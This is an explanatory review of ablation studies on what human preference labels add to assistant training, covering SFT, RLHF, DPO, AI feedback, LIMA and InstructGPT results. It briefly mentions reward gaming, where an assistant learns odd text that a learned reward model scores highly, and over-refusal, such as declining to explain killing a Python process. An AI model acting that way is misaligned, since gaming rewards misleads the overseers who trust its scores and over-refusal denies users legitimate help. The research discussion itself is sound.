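# How much human preference data contributes to the quality and safety of AI assistants: the ablation evidence

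## How assistants are trained and what an ablation can show

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Developers train one in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. During post-training, developers train that network to answer people. They can use example answers, human judgments of which answer is better, similar judgments from another AI, and written rules.

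Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, puts the cost of a single human comparison at one to ten dollars or more, and that of a comparison by a model like GPT-4o at under a cent. Leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The direct way to test whether human comparisons do anything that model comparisons can't is an ablation, which means training the assistant again with one ingredient removed or replaced and measuring what changes. Isolating the effect of one ingredient is difficult because a swap at one step of training tends to cause other changes.

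### Base model and supervised fine-tuning

Training an assistant starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the same weight, whatever the quality of the text around it. So a base model continues a document in the manner of its sources. If prompted with "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well produce another quiz question even though it has the knowledge to answer, because quiz questions on the web often come in lists.

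Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit. Developers collect demonstrations, meaning prompts with a good answer attached, and train the model to imitate them by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the demonstration, and *p* is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, would produce exactly that answer. 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token adds its own loss. That loss is 0.69 if the model gave the token a 50% chance and 0.11 if it gave it 90%. Training raises the probabilities of all the tokens in the demonstration.

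The training loss is computed only on the assistant's side of the conversation. In *Rufus-Air*, a documented open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained on 44.5 billion tokens of conversation, of which 27.0 billion entered the loss. The rest were user messages, system messages and tool outputs.

Either a person or a stronger model can write the demonstrations. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) call the stronger model the teacher in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Whoever writes them, the loss uses only good answers, and it gives a crucial fact in a demonstration no more weight than the filler around it.

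### Learning from comparisons

Preference training adds comparisons between better and worse answers. The idea, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. To make a preference pair, developers sample two answers to the same prompt, usually from the SFT model, and a labeler marks one as chosen and the other as rejected.

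Later assistants followed the training approach of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A label marks one answer in a pair as better than the other, so the chosen answer can still be wrong. The labels are also noisy, as the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

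A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that a labeler would pick the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, the formula gives *e*/(*e* + 1) = 2.718/3.718, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

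Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public datasets. In HH-RLHF, a set of human-labeled conversations from Anthropic, chosen answers averaged −4.23 and rejected answers −8.41. In a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08. The rejected Chatbot Arena answers thus scored about 16 points higher on average than the chosen HH-RLHF answers, but Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets on that basis.

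Next comes reinforcement learning. The assistant (the "policy", written π) writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

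The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes drift from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The drift is measured by the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each sampled answer is under the assistant than under the reference model. If training has doubled an answer's probability, that answer contributes 0.69β to the penalty. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model.

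The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and its scores are accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the assistant can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well, or to repeat a few high-scoring answers.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the labels come from people, and RLAIF when the labels or scores come from an AI. Early work usually used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which, by Wang and colleagues' count, requires holding four models in memory at once: the assistant, the reference, the reward model and a "value" model that estimates the expected reward.

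Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around most of it. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation around, and the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is expensive to estimate. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

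$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *y_w* is the chosen answer, *y_l* is the rejected one, and the ratio ρ is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% for every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

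The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one must grow about 22,000-fold relative to the reference model to reach the 73% from the earlier example with β set to 0.1. Such a large increase is plausible because these are probabilities of whole answers, often hundreds of tokens long, and small changes in the probability of each token multiply.

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO keeps sampling new answers from the model during training. The choice of method can change results by itself, so a fair test of preference labels has to use the same method in every run.

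### What current recipes add

Training has grown beyond its original core, the three-step pipeline of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. Lambert traces this growth from InstructGPT, which used on the order of ten thousand demonstrations, to Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, then added about ten thousand prompts with verifiable rewards. A program determines a verifiable reward by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarizes the division of labor by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

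By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one. Lambert counts nine such specialists behind Kimi K3. Rufus-Air was trained more conventionally, with SFT followed by seven reinforcement learning stages. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is especially easy to game, and a late stage gives the assistant less time to learn to game it.

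An ablation of preference labels tests one of many parts of a training recipe like this. Removing the labels may leave mathematics and coding scores unchanged because those scores come from other stages of training.

### Where human input enters

People can contribute to an assistant by writing the prompts, writing the demonstrations, labeling the preference pairs, writing the instructions or principles that a labeler follows, and evaluating the finished assistant. An "AI feedback" experiment normally replaces people in only one of these five roles.

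The clearest case is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which compared human labels with labels from Google's PaLM 2 on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. The table shows the AI-labeled half of the experiment alongside InstructGPT and Rufus-Air.

| Point of entry | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | AI-labeled arm (Lee and colleagues) | Rufus-Air (Chang and colleagues) |
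|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Customers and contractors | Reddit posts; conversations between people and an assistant | Public datasets, including 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts for the RLHF stage |
| Demonstrations | Contractors | Summaries from Reddit; an already instruction-tuned model for dialogue | 17 public datasets, several with model-written answers |
| Preference labels | Contractors | PaLM 2 | No new ones; an open reward model scores the answers |
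| Instructions to labelers | Detailed guidelines | A written rating prompt, in some variants with hand-picked examples | The annotation protocol behind the open reward model |
| Evaluation | Contractors | Human evaluators | Automatic checks and LLM judges |

The reward model in the AI-labeled arm uses no human preference labels, but people shaped every other row of the table. "No human labels" therefore describes only one row, and readers can easily mistake it for "no human input" when a recipe is advertised as independent of annotators.

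Rufus-Air shows how early human input can enter the training process. Chang and colleagues accurately describe the model as built "without new human annotation". In the RLHF stage, they used only the prompts from HH-RLHF, discarded its human labels, and took the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) relied heavily on people in the first half of the process they used to build the reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Annotators checked preference pairs under a strict protocol that let them consult search engines and language models but forbade them to leave the verdict to a model. Liu and colleagues then gave AI labelers these human-judged pairs as examples for labeling similar ones. They looked for pairs resembling those the reward model got wrong, had them labeled too, and ran this loop eight times, reaching about a million pairs. They then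 scaled up to 26 million pairs with no further human supervision. AI labelers or automatic filters processed most of those pairs, but the standard they applied was derived from human verdicts.

Human preferences can also enter through the AI labeler. Wang and colleagues list GPT-4 among the systems produced by RLHF, so an assistant that learns from GPT-4's answers or judgments is indirectly learning from human preferences. Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using PaLM 2 labelers that had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, but many other experiments use GPT-4 or a similar model.

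Nobody outside the companies can fill in the table for the newest commercial assistants. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He says much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### The ideal experiment

Suppose a team wants to know what human preference labels add over AI ones. It takes one base model, gives it one round of SFT, and samples two answers to each of a fixed set of prompts. People label every pair, and an AI labels the same pairs. The team trains one reward model on each set of labels, with the same architecture and number of examples. It then trains an assistant against each reward model, using the same algorithm, β and amount of compute. Evaluators who did none of the labeling judge the two assistants without knowing which is which. The team also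 repeats the runs to measure how much assistants trained the same way differ by chance. If the difference between the human-label and AI-label assistants is larger than that, it comes from the labels.

Each of those controls guards against a particular confound, meaning a second difference between the runs that could explain the outcome. Keeping the answer pairs the same is the control that experimenters most easily lose. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits preference training into four parts that can vary separately: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during reinforcement learning. That split is useful, but the preference data also has several parts that can vary. HH-RLHF has about 159,000 pairs with human labels, while UltraFeedback, a popular synthetic dataset, has about 61,000 with labels from a model. Even if both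 sets are cut to the same size, switching from one to the other changes the prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the source of the labels.

An ablation also needs to control for the quality of the demonstrations. Many open recipes once took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues call the model that writes demonstrations the teacher and the model that labels preferences the critic. When the critic is stronger, an improvement after the preference stage could come from the comparisons or just from the use of a better model. To test this, Sharma and colleagues compared two arms on the same prompts. One used 10% of the prompts for SFT and 90% for AI preference labels. The other used all of them for SFT, with the critic writing the demonstrations.

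Their evaluators were not independent, though. The same model, with the same instructions, labeled the training pairs and judged the final answers. They chose this design so that differences between the labeling and judging models wouldn't confound the comparison, but the score therefore measures how well each assistant satisfies that particular judge. Human studies have the same problem. InstructGPT's main evaluators were the contractors whose preferences had trained it, and Ouyang and colleagues used a second group of labelers as a check. Reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers left out of training with 69.6%. Changing labelers reduced accuracy only slightly, at least among contractors from the same vendors.

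A good design also needs an arm with no preference training. Otherwise, two sets of labels can look equally good when both are useless. For example, Lee and colleagues found that, after they corrected for answer length, neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement over the SFT model on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, so the comparison on that dataset didn't establish which kind was better.

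Lee and colleagues come closest to the ideal on their three main tasks. They relabeled existing human-labeled pairs, trained both kinds of reward model from the same small version of PaLM 2, used one reinforcement learning method throughout, and had people judge the output. Some differences remain, including the form of the labels. The human labels were all-or-nothing, while the AI labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, averaged over both orders of presentation. Probabilities carry extra information about close calls, regardless of whether a human or a machine made the judgment.

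Most published evidence is weaker than this, and often only compares a model before and after one stage. Chang and colleagues report that the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air raised its win rate on creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, while scores on two mathematics tests and one test of instruction following changed by at most 1.3 points. This is decent evidence about which tasks the stage affects, but it can't separate the effects of the prompts, the reward model, and the penalty on long answers that the team applied at the same time.

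Even a perfect ablation measures only what a component adds to one particular training setup. If the demonstrations come from a teacher model that already learned from human comparisons, removing comparisons from the student's training may make very little difference to the student's quality or safety, because the student learns their effect through the demonstrations.

### How the results are measured

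The **win rate** is the share of prompts on which evaluators prefer one model's answer to another's, so 50% means a draw. Lee and colleagues had people rank the answers without ties. Sharma and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge (a language model that compares or scores answers) picks between the assistant's answer and an older OpenAI model's on 805 instructions. With that many instructions, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way near 50%. A win rate also depends on the opponent. The Rufus-Air figures above are against a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and they can't be converted into a win rate against a current assistant.

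Rankings work badly for measuring safety. Lee and colleagues found that many pairs of answers were equally safe, which left evaluators with nothing to rank. They switched to the **harmless rate**, the share of answers that evaluators call harmless when they judge each one alone. Other studies report an **unsafe rate**, the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge considers to give harmful help. Subtracting one rate from 100% doesn't give the other, because an unsafe rate comes from requests chosen to be dangerous, while a harmless rate can come from ordinary conversations that contain few dangerous requests.

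An assistant that refuses every request would score well on both measures. Measuring **over-refusal**, the refusal of harmless requests, reveals this problem. For example, an assistant over-refuses if it won't tell a user how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program. A lower unsafe rate is an improvement only if over-refusal has not risen with it, so studies that report one without the other leave out essential information.

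The **benchmark average** is the mean score over tests of different skills. Ivison and colleagues use 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The average is useful for ranking training recipes, but it is a poor guide to how each recipe affects particular skills. In an average of six categories, a 30-point drop in safety lowers the result by only five points, and modest gains in other categories can offset most of that.

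Some papers test only the labels or the reward model. Lee and colleagues also report how often the AI labeler agrees with the human label on the same pair. Such figures are easy to produce, but they don't measure the assistant directly. Reward model scores don't carry over well even from one reward model test to another. Liu and colleagues found that as models improved from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, the standard test, their scores on newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes didn't change.

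## What supervised fine-tuning achieves alone

The simplest ablation skips preference training and measures how good the assistant is after SFT alone. In 2023 several teams got surprisingly good results this way, and much of the debate since has been about what their tests measured.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant.

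Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Claude's on 46%, Google Bard's on 58% and DaVinci003's on 65%. DaVinci003 is the older OpenAI model used as the baseline in AlpacaEval, and OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4 outright on 57% of prompts.

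LIMA and DaVinci003 were built on different base models, so comparing them doesn't show that SFT is better than RLHF. The only comparison model that shared LIMA's base model was a version of Alpaca trained on 52,000 model-written demonstrations, and LIMA outperformed it. That is decent evidence that choosing demonstrations well matters more than having many, but it isn't evidence about preference labels, because neither model was trained on preference data. Testing the labels would have required a second version of LIMA with preference training added.

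The demonstrations also reflected some human preferences. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their 1,000 answers from Stack Exchange, using only the top answers to highly rated questions, and only if users' votes had given them a score of at least 10.

LIMA's ablations used 7-billion-parameter models, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles, though the two sources differ in other ways. Enlarging the training set up to 16-fold made no difference. But adding just 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent turns in LIMA's test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%.

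From these results, Zhou and colleagues proposed the **superficial alignment hypothesis**, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to people.

### Which words tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning affects individual tokens. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions.

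"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama-2-7b with its chat version, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The two models differed most at the start of an answer, and the difference shrank as the answer went on.

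Two other pairs, in which the tuned model had only SFT, showed similarly few shifts, many of them in the same words. The measure therefore can't show what RLHF adds to SFT.

The share of tokens outside the base model's top three is also a poor measure of how much the changes matter. The Llama chat model's answers averaged 247 words, so even at one token per word, about 19 tokens per answer fell outside the top three, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns help into a refusal. The base model also always continued from the tuned model's opening, which removes most of the difficulty of getting a base model to answer at all.

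Lin and colleagues also tried replacing tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of the assistant's role and three example answers before every question, 1,011 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The Mistral-7b base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own SFT version. Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's SFT and RLHF. But the weaker Llama-2-7b scored lower with URIAL, at 4.33, than its chat version, at 4.47.

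These results show how much a strong base model can do when prompted well. They don't show that human preferences were unnecessary, because Lin and colleagues modeled their example answers on ChatGPT's, with an engaging opening, a numbered list, and a short summary. They suspected that ChatGPT favored lists because OpenAI's reward model had learned to prefer them from human feedback. If so, the base model needed only three examples to copy a style that took many human comparisons to find.

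### Style saturates before ability does

The main challenge to the hypothesis came from tests with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8b on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

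The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got about a third as many answers right, presumably because its answers looked more like a chatbot's. This should worry anyone who relies on win rates. On questions that need several facts chained together, however, the judge preferred the more accurate model, which scored 36% against the other's 21%.

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew to full size. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. LIMA's scores therefore seem to have plateaued because people and ChatGPT were rating open-ended answers, where style counts for a lot.

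Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that can be measured. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they ask for the length of the shortest program *P* that uses the model to reach the target:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

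The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so the formula measures LIMA's 1,000 examples and URIAL's three on the same scale. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the minimum program length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

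Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the program length needed to reach a given score in mathematics, translation and instruction following with two families of open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Reaching the best available score typically took megabytes to gigabytes with a model that had only been pretrained, but several orders of magnitude less after post-training.

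Both sides were partly right, because the base model makes the ability reachable, but reaching it can still take a lot of data. This doesn't settle which training signal to use, since the measure includes only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Choosing a thousand demonstrations may take a great deal of human judgment even though they take up little space.

### Copying a stronger model

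LIMA's demonstrations came mostly from people. A cheaper approach was to train an open model on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT conversations.

On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models scored lower on factual questions after this training than before it. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion model from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31.

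The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. GPT-4 rated 98% of the copy's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. Raters without expertise or much time easily missed the copies' errors. The copies also became less toxic because they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does.

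Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the two models scored 22 and 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a stronger base model or a far larger and more varied dataset. They also repeated other researchers' warning that a demonstration containing facts the base model never learned may teach it to guess.

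Developers have since produced both better base models and more data. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the Alpaca dataset at about 10 million training tokens and Tülu 3's at about 500 million. He puts OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of worked reasoning, at around 10 billion, more than 60 times the size of Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset. Lambert says answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because they are better than most people can write at scale.

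The "false promise" in the title has not held up as a forecast about imitation, though the finding that style can hide a lack of knowledge has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behavior it would not have produced on its own. If the penalty for drift is strong, reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model could already do. If that is right, "SFT teaches style, reinforcement learning teaches ability" is a poor rule of thumb.

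### The teacher and the critic

Once strong models were writing demonstrations, it became less clear what preference labels from those same models added. The most direct test is a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They started with about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted, in which the answers came from GPT-3.5. They then had GPT-4 and an early Claude answer the same prompts, so they could change the teacher model while keeping the prompts fixed.

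The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The arms with AI feedback used only a tenth of the prompts for SFT. This made little difference, because Llama-7b did almost as well after SFT on that tenth as on all of them. Each preference pair combined an answer from the teacher with one from the SFT model, which worked better than using two answers from the SFT model. The critic labeled the pairs, the model was trained on them with DPO, and the same critic then judged the outputs on AlpacaEval.

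| Demonstrations | Preference labels | Result with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Clearly better than the baseline, by over 10 points in some cases; only a modest gain for Llama-7b |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | Equal to or better than GPT-3.5 demonstrations with GPT-4 labels, for every base model |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

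The last two rows suggest that most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in the first two came from bringing in GPT-4, and that having GPT-4 write answers worked at least as well as having it compare them. The pattern was the same with Claude as teacher and critic.

In an appendix to their conference version, Sharma and colleagues repeat part of the test on Mistral-7b with PPO. Starting from the GPT-3.5 SFT model, PPO with GPT-4 feedback gained at most 3.4 points and DPO gained 14.4. SFT on GPT-4's answers gained roughly 20 points. The team suspected that a small computing budget had limited PPO's gains, so these figures are weak evidence of how PPO compares with DPO.

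Using GPT-4 as both critic and judge ought to have favored the assistants trained on its preferences, which makes the success of plain SFT more striking. But there may also be a bias toward SFT, because a model may rate text that resembles its own more highly, and GPT-4 was grading imitations of its own answers. The answers were also short by current standards, since the team cut each training prompt and answer to 512 tokens combined.

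### Why copying can beat feedback

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with different payoffs. Their 100 options represent possible answers, ordered from worst to best. A strong teacher mostly picks answers around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picks answers around the 40th.

In the SFT version, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's picks. In the feedback version, the student makes 500,000 pairs of picks, and a critic labels each pair according to the true payoffs. A reward model learns from the labels. The exact solution behind DPO then gives the new policy by multiplying the student's original probabilities by *e*^(*r*/β), with β set to 0.1. Feedback improves the student, but imitation gives a higher average payoff because the student's own picks include almost no excellent answers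 for the critic to mark as chosen.

This is hard to overcome. Suppose the student picks a mediocre answer 10% of the time and an excellent one once in a million. With β at 0.1, the excellent answer needs a reward advantage of 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15, to become equally likely. It would also appear only about once among the million picks in the pairs, so the reward model would have almost no data from which to learn its score. A lower β reduces the advantage needed but magnifies the reward model's mistakes.

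The example fits the part of the experiment where GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations well. The pairs there contained no answers of GPT-4's quality, and labeling them with GPT-4 could not change that. The example is a weaker explanation for why feedback added so little after SFT on GPT-4's answers, because half the answers in those pairs came from GPT-4.

Another test suggests that the base model affects win rate more than the preference pairs do. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference pairs of two models, so that each trained on pairs built around the other's answers. Llama-7b's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral-7b's, while Mistral-7b's was 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama-7b's. Both changes are close to sampling error, and Llama-7b remained more than 20 points behind after the swap.

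The bandit example also shows that feedback should outperform imitation when the student sometimes produces better answers than the teacher usually does. A critic can pick out those answers, and training can make them common. Imitation cannot do this because it copies the teacher's ordinary answers along with its best.

### Why the result may not carry over to people

None of these runs used human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT would also be enough with human data. They point to the documented gains of RLHF over SFT and suggest that people who write demonstrations in bulk may lack the incentive or knowledge to write detailed, insightful answers. The same people may still prefer such an answer when they see it next to a poor one, so human comparisons can make an assistant's answers better than human demonstrations.

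Comparing two answers usually takes a person less effort than writing one, but it can take a language model more computation, because the model has to process both answers along with the prompt. GPT-4 can also write answers as good as the ones it prefers, so training on its comparisons adds less to training on its demonstrations.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. It also applies best when people write the demonstrations in a hurry, and Lambert reports that strong models now write most of them. If human comparisons still help when models write the demonstrations, the difference between judging and writing can't be the whole reason.

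### The gap after strong demonstrations

Newer experiments have tested whether preference training still helps after SFT on a strong model's answers. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) is too small to settle the question. In its tests on the 350-million-parameter model OPT-350M, DPO alone did worse than SFT, while DPO after SFT still helped. But DPO ran for one pass over the data and SFT for two, the labels were noisy, and the base model often gave empty or irrelevant answers.

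*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one of the model families Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied, offers better evidence. Further SFT on answers from the stronger model Qwen3-32B lowered the scores of an already fine-tuned Olmo, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a weaker one, raised them. The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models for 1,000 steps using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the SFT model never overtook the DPO model.

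Preference training closed some of the gap. The team treated the larger model's answer in each pair as the better one, without any human judgment.

Lambert describes another weakness of copying fixed answers. During SFT, the student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. One odd token can lead it into text unlike its training data, where the next mistake is more likely. In the classical theory of imitation learning, a student that departs from its teacher at a small rate ε per step can accumulate errors proportional to ε*L*² over *L* steps. Training on the student's own attempts can reduce that to ε*L*, a bound 1,000 times lower for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, since the theory's assumptions don't fit them exactly.

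The remedy is **on-policy distillation**. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probability for each token the student chose. If the teacher gives a token 60% and the student gave it 30%, the reward for that token is log 2, or 0.69. If the percentages are swapped, the reward is -0.69. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation like this, which need no preference labels from people or from an AI. Olmo's improvement can't have come from learning from its own mistakes, though, because Qwen models wrote both answers in each of its preference pairs.

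## What reinforcement learning on human comparisons added in InstructGPT and Llama 2

The best-known evidence that training on human comparisons improves a model beyond SFT comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. In both projects, people wrote the demonstrations and labeled the preference pairs, a case that Sharma and colleagues' experiments with AI labels left open. Both models are obsolete, but Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so these older papers still provide much of the evidence.

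### The summarization precedent

OpenAI first got the method to work well on a narrower task, summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained language models with SFT on about 123,000 posts whose writers had added short summaries. Paid labelers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model for PPO.

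Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those from an SFT model ten times larger 43% of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, 45% of the RLHF model's summaries got the top mark for overall quality, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the posters. The RLHF model's longer summaries accounted for about a third of its lead over the SFT model at that size.

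The experiment's weak point is its demonstrations. Reddit users had quickly written a line or two about their own posts, while the comparisons came from labelers whom the researchers had trained, coached and monitored for thousands of hours. The results therefore partly reflect how carefully each kind of data was produced. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations as comparisons, and they left that ablation to others.

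A smaller test in the same paper is more informative about the labels. The team sampled many summaries for each post and kept the one that scored highest on either the reward model or ROUGE, an automatic metric that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference. As they sampled more summaries, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The selection procedure was the same, so the difference came from the score. This is good evidence that the labels contained information about quality that ROUGE doesn't capture, though ROUGE is a far weaker baseline than a modern LLM judge.

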